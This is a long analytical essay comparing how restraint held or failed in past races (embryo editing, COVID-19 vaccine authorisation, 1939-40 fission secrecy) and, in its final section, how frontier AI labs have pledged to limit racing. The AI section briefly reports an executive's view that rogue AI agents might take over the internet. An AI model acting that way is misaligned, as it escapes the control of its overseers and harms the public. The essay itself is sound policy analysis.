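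These promises describe the companies' present intentions, which can change. When an interviewer asked Tie whether she would always oppose editing to enhance healthy children, she replied, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that" (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, 2026). She mentioned a strong gut reaction "as of right now", which leaves room for a different answer later.

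Origin's first treatment may be mitochondrial replacement, which does not edit genes. It combines the parents' main DNA with a donor egg's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Tie says the company will offer this in the United States only if lawmakers authorise it. She has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to let patients use unapproved treatments, as a possible legal route, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*.

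The science has improved since 2018. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, on human embryos. Unlike He Jiankui's embryos, these did not become children, according to Scientific American. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, will support the next stage, including work on avoiding mosaic embryos (Zimmer 2026). The lack of reported problems in He's twins is very weak evidence of safety, though some people see it as support, because outsiders know little about the girls' health and harm might not appear for decades.

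In 2025 three organisations that work on cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies as well as researchers. Many of the organisations' members develop treatments for existing patients and could suffer from another scandal over gene-edited babies, so it is in their interest to support the norm. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. The stem cell biologist Knoepfler also wants a temporary moratorium (2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*).

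A fixed term is simpler than the conditions set in 2015, because nobody can claim to have met it early. But these organisations can't enforce it any more than the summit could. The topic has also become more respectable. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* reports that Tie and her Harvard opponent both argued in favour when the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, held a debate on editing human embryos in April 2026.

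### American and British law

In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since such a trial needs the agency's permission, nobody can lawfully run one. Because the agency can't review proposals for these trials, it also can't set safety conditions for them.

A separate provision forbids federal spending on research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private companies fund such research, which is legal in most states. The government therefore has little say in the laboratory work, much as the Medical Research Council had little say over Edwards and Steptoe after it refused to fund them.

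Britain's IVF law lets licensed laboratories edit embryos but forbids anyone to start a pregnancy with one. Neither country's law covers a clinic abroad. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing, none allowed it, and the rest had not clearly forbidden it. He Jiankui had considered Thailand for his medical tourism company because the country's rules might be friendlier, and Preventive has reportedly shown interest in the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. John Zhang had already gone to Mexico to perform mitochondrial replacement, which the United States did not allow, and in 2016 the news of the first "three-parent baby" made him famous.

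## A regulator that every firm must pass: COVID-19 vaccines

A firm that wanted to sell a COVID-19 vaccine to Americans in 2020 needed the FDA's consent, whereas people who disliked the rules on editing embryos could look for a country with looser ones. By October more than 180 experimental vaccines were in development, and ten were in phase 3, the large final trial that compares a vaccine with a placebo, according to BIO (2020), a trade group for biotechnology firms. Despite this intense competition, no firm asked the FDA to authorise a vaccine until a large trial had shown that it worked and had gathered about two months of safety data.

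### Nine signatures before an election

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020, and his officials had already pressed the FDA about treatments. In March the agency authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, then withdrew the authorisation in June because the drug did not work. On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, the White House called a press conference to promote blood plasma from recovered patients. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn badly overstated the evidence at the event and later apologised. These details come from a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel that interviewed Hahn and read thousands of pages of officials' correspondence.

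The public was losing confidence. In Pew polls cited by the economist McKenzie, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September. In another poll, reported in *5 requests biotech CEOs have for their peers, the FDA* (Becker's Hospital Review), 78 percent of respondents thought politics had too much influence on vaccine approval.

On 8 September the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint pledge, which Pfizer published. They promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first, keep high standards in trials and manufacturing, and work towards a sufficient supply, including for the rest of the world. They also promised to apply for authorisation only after demonstrating safety and efficacy in a phase 3 study that met the requirements of expert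 regulators "such as FDA".

The pledge included no penalty, no one to check compliance and no set period for following trial volunteers. Only three companies had begun a phase 3 trial in the United States by then. Most of the signatories were a long way from applying, so they had to do little to keep the promise, and it might even have slowed the companies ahead of them.

### Two months of follow-up

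The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective. Hahn told the subcommittee that over the summer the agency also informally told manufacturers how long to watch for side effects. The agency put this in writing in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), where it asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had to have reached the two-month mark. It also wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least a month, and about five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group to check whether the vaccine made the disease worse.

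Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA office that reviews vaccines, gave the reasons for a two-month minimum in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harms plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to observe and assess them. A shorter trial would also miss any loss of protection in the second month. For a full licence, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing.

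The FDA sent the guidance to the White House in September, and officials there objected to the two-month requirement because it would push authorisation past the election. Trump called the guidance "a political move". On 1 October BIO, whose members were developing the vaccines, asked the health secretary to release it. Five days later the FDA published the same criteria in an appendix to briefing papers for its advisory committee. Hahn had told the White House this was coming but had not asked permission. Later that day the White House approved the formal guidance.

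The guidance was officially only a recommendation. A firm could propose another approach, but the FDA would judge that approach too. Mezher (2020) reported in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he could not imagine a vaccine maker challenging the agency's role.

The rule changed Pfizer's timetable. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech had planned to seek review as early as October, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Pfizer to apply for COVID-19 vaccine EUA after mid-November safety data milestone* (2020). Their trial began on 27 July with doses three weeks apart, so the first volunteers could not reach two months of follow-up until mid-October, and it would take until November for half of all volunteers to reach it. On 16 October Bourla wrote in *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* that the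 firm might know by the end of the month whether the vaccine worked but would not apply until it had the required safety data, which he expected in the third week of November.

The two companies also gave up an early look at their results. They had planned for outside experts to analyse the data after 32 volunteers caught COVID-19, but the FDA urged them to wait for more cases, and they settled on 62. Science reported that they stored nasal swabs without testing them until the FDA approved the change, because confirming a 32nd case would have triggered the analysis under the old plan. The FDA approved the change on 3 November, election day. By 8 November they had 94 cases, and the next day Pfizer (2020) announced that the vaccine appeared to be more than 90 percent effective. They applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. It authorised Moderna's vaccine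 a week later.

Trump accused Pfizer and the FDA of holding back the news to hurt him. *Science* found no evidence of this, and both companies denied it. The accusation returned in a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025). The drug company GSK had told the committee that Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist, said senior colleagues had deliberately slowed the testing. Dormitzer told Fierce Pharma that he and others had done everything they could to reach the FDA quickly. The stored swabs did delay the result by some days, but Pfizer could not have applied earlier even with a faster result, because the safety data were not ready.

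### Where the time was saved

Vaccine makers saved time mostly by overlapping steps that they normally do in sequence. Pfizer combined phases 2 and 3 in one trial. The FDA let firms apply on an interim analysis of phase 3 while they continued to follow volunteers from all phases. The epidemic also sped up Pfizer's result, because cases among its volunteers rose from one or two a day to ten or more late in the trial.

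Firms usually wait to manufacture a vaccine until they know it works. In 2020 they built production lines and made doses before they knew, accepting that they might have to throw everything away. Pfizer did this largely with its own money. The US government took on much of the risk for several other firms through Operation Warp Speed, which paid for research and manufacturing and ordered doses in advance. Manufacturing early risked investors' and taxpayers' money, but it did not endanger the people who took the vaccine, as skipping a trial would have.

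The FDA did shorten one check, accepting two months of follow-up instead of the usual six. It treated the rest as postponed and expected firms to keep their trials running after authorisation. Pfizer promised to monitor its volunteers for two years.

### Sputnik V

Russia registered a vaccine on 11 August 2020, before its phase 3 trial had begun. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had given it to two groups of 38 volunteers and published no results, according to Meduza (2020). A vaccine that seriously harmed one person in 50 would have a better than one-in-five chance of harming none of 76 volunteers. An emergency decree allowed provisional approval, valid until the end of the year, before large trials. Doctors and teachers were to be vaccinated first. The researchers would not monitor the health of people vaccinated outside the trial.

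The pledge came four weeks later, and Gamaleya was not among its signers. The American rule applied only to firms seeking the American market, so Gamaleya could vaccinate Russians without meeting it. The Russian government controlled the country's own regulator, but it also financed the vaccine through a state investment fund and named it Sputnik V, after the first satellite. President Putin announced the registration himself and said that one of his daughters had taken the vaccine. China had approved a vaccine from CanSino Biologics for its soldiers earlier, on 29 June.

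The BMJ later reported interim phase 3 results that put Sputnik V's efficacy at 91.6 percent, based on 14,964 people who received the vaccine and 4,902 who received a placebo. As with the first IVF babies, this good outcome doesn't show that officials knew the risk was small when they took it.

The White House had also pressed for speed. A regulator can hold back rival firms and still fail if its own government pushes it to hurry, and in September 2020 the FDA came fairly close to losing control of its standard.

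### Why the firms kept to the standard

The evidence is strongest for the regulator's veto. Pfizer signed the pledge on 8 September, but three weeks later its chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still projecting a result in October. Applying then could have been consistent with the pledge, because an early look at a phase 3 trial is still phase 3 evidence, but the regulator's two-month requirement ruled it out. Public criticism probably helped too, although the critics could not have stopped a sale. Penn LDI's *6 Days After Letter From 65 Top Health Experts, Pfizer Backs Off* (2020) recounts that Bourla retreated from his October prediction six days after the experts wrote to him.

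AstraZeneca's case shows even more clearly that the FDA's veto was distinct from the pledge. Britain authorised the company's vaccine at the end of December 2020, after trials in Britain, Brazil and South Africa. That satisfied the pledge's requirement of approval by an expert regulator, but the FDA still insisted on data from the company's American trial. An opinion article in Fortune (2021) called this delay "indefensible" while thousands of Americans were dying every day, but the FDA never authorised the vaccine.

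Fear of a disaster also mattered. If one vaccine had hurt people, many would have refused all of them, so every firm had a stake in its rivals' caution. This explains why the industry's trade group lobbied for a rule that would slow its members. It explains less well why each firm would wait without the rule, because a firm that applied early would have kept the sales for itself and shared the damage to public trust with everyone else.

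Advance purchases reduced the financial loss from coming second. In the summer of 2020, before it knew which vaccines would work, the US government ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, 100 million from Moderna for about $1.5 billion and 100 million from Johnson & Johnson for about $1 billion, along with doses from other firms. Several firms could therefore be rewarded, but Pfizer would be paid only for doses delivered after the FDA had authorised them, so its order gave it no reward for skipping the regulator. In Hill and Stein's model of scientific credit, a better reward for second place also reduces the incentive to rush. Supply was so short for the first few months that a firm arriving weeks late could still sell everything it made. The purchases probably made the FDA's rule easier to accept, but they cannot explain the timing, since Pfizer had its order in July and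 kept its October plan.

Fear of lawsuits explains little of the firms' caution. A federal declaration early in 2020 protected makers of COVID-19 vaccines from almost all injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct. If anything, this removed a reason for caution, though firms could still lose their reputations.

### What the pledge added

Most of the pledge repeated what the FDA already expected, and its text said the agency had set clear criteria. But those criteria were policy, and the law on emergency authorisation requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A commissioner who gave in to the White House could have accepted much weaker evidence, as the plasma episode had suggested.

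The pledge offered some protection against that. The FDA can hardly authorise a vaccine if the maker will not submit the data, and nine firms had now publicly promised not to apply without a phase 3 result. Breaking that promise would have embarrassed them. The pledge may also have made it harder for officials to portray the FDA's standard as a plot against the president, because the companies with the most to gain from speed had endorsed large trials too. The FDA kept its standard, so the promise was never tested.

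### What monitoring found afterwards

About half of Pfizer's 43,538 volunteers received the vaccine. A group of that size has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 7,000, but doctors might not recognise a single case as a side effect. Rarer harms appeared only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

| Vaccine | Harm | What regulators and health agencies counted |
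|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and Moderna | Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle | About 41 reports per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 (United States, June 2021) |
| AstraZeneca | Blood clots with low platelets | 86 cases reviewed, 18 of them fatal, when about 25 million people had been vaccinated (Europe, April 2021) |
| Johnson & Johnson | Blood clots with low platelets | 60 cases, 9 of them fatal, or about 3 per million doses (United States, May 2022) |

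Myocarditis usually began within a week of the second dose, and the clots mostly within two or three weeks of vaccination. Both fell well inside the two-month window, so exposing them would have required a much larger trial rather than a longer wait. The FDA had expected to miss some rare harms, and Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine division, said in October 2020 that monitoring would continue after authorisation for that reason.

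In November 2025 Marks's successor, Vinay Prasad, told staff in an email that the vaccines had contributed to the deaths of at least 10 children. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do*, which quotes the Washington Post's report of the email, objects that a count of deaths means little without comparing it to the number of deaths that vaccination prevented. The same objection applies to the follow-up rule, which also led to deaths.

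### What the wait cost

The economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. The journalist Brendan Borrell, who wrote a book on the vaccine race, thought this far too high. In an article excerpted by Hot Air (2022), he argued that Jones's figure was based on a delay of six to eight weeks, while the rule had delayed the vaccine by two to three weeks at most. Without the rule, Pfizer might have applied before the election and begun deliveries in the third week of November.

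Few doses existed then, so they would have been most useful in nursing homes, where 1.4 million elderly people lived and about 5,000 were dying of COVID-19 each week by early December. Two or three weeks at that rate comes to 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. The vaccine could not have prevented all of them, because it takes time to work and staff could not have reached every home at once. Even a few thousand deaths would be a serious harm from a precaution that uncovered no reason to withhold the vaccine.

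The FDA defended its pace by arguing that haste could have destroyed confidence in the vaccines. Borrell doubted that this would have mattered much at first, since demand exceeded supply for about four months and plenty of people were willing to be vaccinated early. Trust probably mattered more later, when health officials had to persuade hesitant people, but nobody can measure how many of them agreed to be vaccinated because of the extra weeks.

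Some critics blamed the delay more on the FDA's review than on the rule. The Dispatch's *FDA Career Staff Are Delaying the Vaccine As Thousands of Americans Die* estimated that about 27,000 Americans would die while Pfizer's application waited almost three weeks for a public meeting. Borrell thought the FDA could have saved about a week, as British regulators did.

A compassionate use programme could also have protected nursing homes without weakening the standard for everyone else. Doctors could have prescribed the vaccine to residents while the trials gathered the remaining safety data. According to Marks, Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus coordinator, asked Hahn and Anthony Fauci to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply for such a programme, but it never went ahead.

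## What separated restraint from haste across the cases

A gatekeeper's power seems to explain some of the restraint, but it cannot explain all of it. The FDA could hold back every firm that wanted to sell a vaccine in America, whereas the Medical Research Council could only refuse to fund Edwards and Steptoe. Yet molecular biologists stopped in 1974 when nobody could have forced them to.

The table compares one limit from each race on seven factors. The limits are the Council's 1971 refusal, the May 2000 genome truce, the 1974 recombinant DNA pause, the 2012 flu pause, the 2015 norm against pregnancies with edited embryos, and the FDA's 2020 demand for two months of safety data.

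| Factor | IVF | Genome | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Edited embryos | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper over something every rival needed | No | No | Not during the pause; NIH grants later | Partly, through US grants | No | Yes, for the US market |
| Exit | Easy | Easy | Easy | Open to teams with other funders | Easy | Hard, except to other markets |
| Others would see a breach before it paid off | Yes, but could not act | No | Probably | Probably | Some did, but kept quiet | Yes |
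| Value of second place | Varied widely | High, after a tie | High | High for the two leaders | Probably low | High |
| Distance from the prize | Seven years | Weeks | Years | Already won | Three years | Weeks |
| Harm to the teams themselves | No | No | Laboratory staff at risk | Laboratory staff at risk | No | Commercial only |
| Stated terms for ending | None | Joint publication | A meeting within months | 60 days, then open-ended | Conditions, but no judge | Two months of data |
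| Did the limit hold? | No | Yes, but it slowed nobody | Yes | Yes, for a year | No | Yes |

### Control, exit and detection

Stopping a team that does not want to stop seems to require a gatekeeper. Pfizer hoped to apply for vaccine authorization in October 2020, but the FDA's rule made that impossible. Nobody had comparable power over He Jiankui's secret project, or over private IVF clinics before 1990. The two scientific pauses show that willing teams can hold back without a gatekeeper for a while, but in both fields funders later wrote rules that also applied to scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated.

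The Council's refusal failed because it was easy to get around. Scientists could also have gotten around the 1974 limit, but none are known to have done so. Blocking workarounds therefore seems necessary when someone imposes a limit on unwilling teams, but only helpful when scientists choose the limit themselves.

Detection did little good unless the person who noticed was able and willing to stop the work. He Jiankui's confidants were not, and neither was the NIH official who heard about the uncertified plasmid. The FDA saw a firm's data before any sale and could refuse permission. Detection alone was not enough in any of the six races, except perhaps in 1974, when publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed it. The threat of exposure works badly if the harm comes before publication, as it did with the edited twins.

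### The prize and its distance

Second place carried a good reward in the genome and vaccine races, as Hill and Stein's model would predict. Yet Pfizer's advance order did not slow the company down, and the genome truce came too late to slow anyone. Second place probably didn't matter to He Jiankui, because he had no known rival and wanted to be first. A good reward for second place seems to help, but the evidence is weak.

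Two of the three limits set early in a race failed, in IVF and embryo editing, while all three set late held. This is surprising because, in theory, rivals should accept a limit more easily when nobody is close to winning. But the late limits mostly demanded less. The genome truce required no delay, and the flu pause let the leaders keep the results they already had. Only the FDA made firms that were close to winning give up time that mattered to them, and it had a veto. Setting a limit early seems to affect how much willing rivals will give up, as in 1974, but it does not restrain an unwilling one.

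### Shared danger and an end date

Restraint held in both races where an accident would probably have reached laboratory staff first, so personal risk may have encouraged it. But Fouchier joined the flu pause under pressure from colleagues, which hardly suggests that he feared for his own safety. Many of the teams had more reason to fear a loss that would hit the whole field, such as outside regulation or a collapse of public trust. He Jiankui went ahead even though he had warned of such a loss himself. A shared danger therefore encourages restraint but cannot be relied on to stop everyone.

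Both scientific pauses had stated terms for ending, which probably made them easier to join. The flu pause outlasted its original 60 days, so such terms were not essential once a pause had begun. Who decides whether the terms have been met seems more important. The FDA could check for two months of follow-up, but He Jiankui judged for himself whether he had met the 2017 criteria.

Across the six races, a limit held when every team capable of breaking it was either willing to stop or unable to continue. This is nearly a truism, but it is a reason to look at the least willing team rather than at how many others have signed.

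### Fission in 1939

Nuclear fission is a useful test because physicists tried twice in about fifteen months to keep their results secret, and only the second attempt succeeded.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. If a neutron made a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction might grow into an enormous explosion. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. His patents also made them suspect that he wanted money.

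In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. He wanted secrecy if the split released new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi put the chance of new neutrons at about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

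On 2 February Szilard sent a weak appeal to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was the main competition. He said that physicists in New York might agree on some form of secrecy, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

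The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay publication. When he heard about the French paper, he wanted to publish everything. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to give in if the Americans held out, because they could read his results but he could not read theirs. Until he gave in, though, the French would get all the credit.

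Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf made a better offer on 31 March. Laboratories would send their papers to journals as usual to establish priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft supported the plan and expected *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed despite doubting that it would work. A rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington also promised to hold back, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

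The commitment was conditional. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist in the group, warned a colleague in England that the Americans could lose out if they didn't publish and scientists elsewhere did.

The French called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and then decided to publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They expected private manuscripts to leak to Germany, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting. They also wanted to be first because they needed money to develop nuclear power.

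An American news report had made matters worse by treating the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie group's work. The Carnegie physicists had seen only the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. In the US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* instead, but he may mean the same Carnegie result.

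George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish too. According to Szilard, this was partly because Rabi mistakenly concluded that the results had leaked. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would make a chain reaction plausible. Governments reacted quickly, according to the historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens. Two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about an explosive on 24 April, a British minister asked for Belgian uranium to be bought on 26 April, and German officials held a conference on uranium on 29 April. Soviet physicists also took notice.

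### The journals' arrangement of 1940

After war began that September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard persuaded people one at a time. He withheld his own paper on reactors and talked a graduate student into holding back a thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, since they were not yet established and would suffer most from not publishing. When he asked the government's uranium committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

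In June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was organising a more general system through the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Editors sent Breit any paper they were unsure about publishing. He circulated it to a small committee of physicists and then told the editors whether to print it. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. The system was voluntary, and within weeks it covered American fission research.

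The authors still received credit. In March 1946 Tate released 18 withheld letters and articles, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). The papers printed that April included two on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in early 1941. Two of their authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

Breit's plan and the failed plan of 1939 both protected priority, but the war had changed conditions by the time Breit acted. The French had stopped publishing, so American physicists no longer had to fear that Paris would publish before them. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had an official position and went straight to the journals, which every American physicist needed for credit.

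The comparison therefore supports two findings from the six races: gatekeepers help, and one unwilling team can defeat everyone else. It also confirms that good terms for the loser are not enough. Distance from the prize again explains little, because several physicists already had important results in 1940. Neither plan had an end date. Physicists in 1940 also shared an enemy, unlike the teams in the six races.

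Because Germany was the enemy, it is doubtful whether the physicists' arrangement was restraint at all. It limited publication but not research, and some of the same physicists were asking the government for money to go faster. The American laboratories shared the sacrifice of early credit, but the arrangement was also a way for them to compete with Germany.

It may have worked in that second sense. In 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Pegram asked him not to publish the figure. German physicists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may have mattered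 little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy could also alert outsiders to the research it concealed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nuclear papers had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that the West was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

### Earlier studies of restraint

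Other researchers have compared cases like these, often to learn what might restrain dangerous AI. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Jiayuan Loke's study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers six efforts, including Szilard's and the Asilomar conference. Loke found that private actors were more likely to limit themselves when the risk was salient, the government seemed ready to step in, the field was small, and gatekeepers and respected scientists supported the effort. Most of these factors fit the recombinant DNA and flu pauses. But the norm on embryos failed despite impressive scientific support, and in 1940 the American government was not threatening to step in. These factors may better explain how an effort starts than whether it lasts.

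*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) gives a similar list for recombinant DNA, adding fear of lawsuits and the cooperation of funding bodies. Grace also asks whether the precautions would have been worth taking even if the danger wasn't real. Better physical containment would have been, because many newcomers to the field had little training in laboratory safety. The pause would have had hardly any value, so the scientists who accepted it made a real sacrifice.

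*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, discusses three examples of people giving up a valuable technology because it would harm others: geoengineering to cool the climate, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. If these examples are sound, teams can hold back even when they are not in danger themselves. The paper concludes that social norms are strongest when enforceable regulation supports them, which agrees with the contrast between the vaccine and embryo races. Norms among scientists can also depend on very few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

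The same article explains that a regulator may hold firm even when this badly hurts the public, because people blame it for approving something harmful but seldom for refusing something good. The article's main doubt is whether anyone was tempted to rush, since a firm could not have collected most of the value of an earlier vaccine. That doubt also applies to the 2020 race, when doses were so scarce that a few weeks' wait may have harmed the public far more than Pfizer.

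Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas thinks restraint is more common than people assume, and easier when development is long and uncertain and yields nothing profitable along the way, when one institution owns the technology, or when the public dislikes it. Mirror bacteria fit the first condition well. But in many of his cases a government dropped its own project, sometimes because of cost or infighting, which is easier than getting rivals to stop together.

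On exit, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that countries that flout international norms rarely attract innovation, because inventors also need capital, educated people and the rule of law. The six races partly support this. The most important exits were to places with strong laboratories, such as Melbourne and Rotterdam, and He Jiankui worked in Shenzhen. One doctor did go to Mexico to perform mitochondrial replacement, but he brought his expertise from New York. A limit covering the main research countries may therefore be enough to delay an invention, though the essay warns that copying is much harder to prevent.

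### Too many explanations for six races

Seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and the table has only six races. The factors also tend to occur together. The vaccine race had a strong gatekeeper, good detection, a valuable second place and clear terms, so we cannot tell from its outcome which of them was enough. Changes within a single race are more informative. Pfizer's timetable, for example, changed with the FDA's rule but not with the advance order or the pledge. The two fission plans also allow a comparison within one race, although the war changed several things at once.

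Some of the outcomes are open to dispute. A single breach could count as a failure of the embryo norm, although nearly every laboratory kept to it. Someone who thinks the primate studies were unnecessary would not call Edwards and Steptoe hasty. If the genome truce does not count as restraint, because it slowed nobody, much of the evidence for sharing credit disappears. Historians also differ somewhat on the fission case. According to the summary of Grace's report, Szilard's secrecy campaign largely ended when Joliot-Curie refused to join, while Weart thinks it succeeded late, in 1940.

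The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) warns against reading too much into the history of the atomic bomb in particular, comparing it to "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which can reveal dangers but is not a map.

More cases would help, but good ones are scarce. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two occasions when scientists called for a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the issues, along with several other contenders. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint in general, many of which still need proper study. He points out that people remember the weapons governments built and forget the proposals they dropped, and that the motives for dropping them are often unclear. Successful restraint probably goes unrecorded most often when it comes early, before anyone has a result to withhold or a rival to accuse.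 The famous races may therefore make early limits look less effective than they are.

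## What frontier AI labs have promised about racing

The physicists of 1939 and the flu researchers of 2012 worked out their limits in a hurry, after someone had obtained an alarming result. AI companies started earlier. OpenAI published its first promise about racing in 2018, before it had a product to sell, and its main competitors made their own from 2023 onwards. The companies have since rewritten most of these promises, usually in ways that leave them freer to respond to one another.

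### The race in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) lead the race. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, calls them the four biggest labs. Chinese developers are behind them but still competing.

Scientific credit matters less here than in the earlier races because the companies are competing for larger prizes, including money and power. Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading for stock market listings that could break records, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI has postponed its own until at least 2027, citing safety work. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", Euronews (2026) reported.

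Berkowitz suggests that slowing down might cost the companies only the difference between historic riches and slightly less historic riches. If so, second place pays well, and Hill and Stein's model would predict little rushing. But a company whose models could do AI research on their own might get far ahead of its rivals, and second place could then be worth much less.

The companies have not agreed on a finish line. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic watches for a more specific point, when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in the same time.

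In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automating research, but said this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had sped up drastically since about the summer. Berkowitz reports that he also thought rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Executives have reasons to exaggerate their products' power. Anthropic's difficulty ruling out that its model had crossed the threshold is better evidence, because crossing it would have given the company extra duties.

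### A promise to step aside

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it feared the late stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

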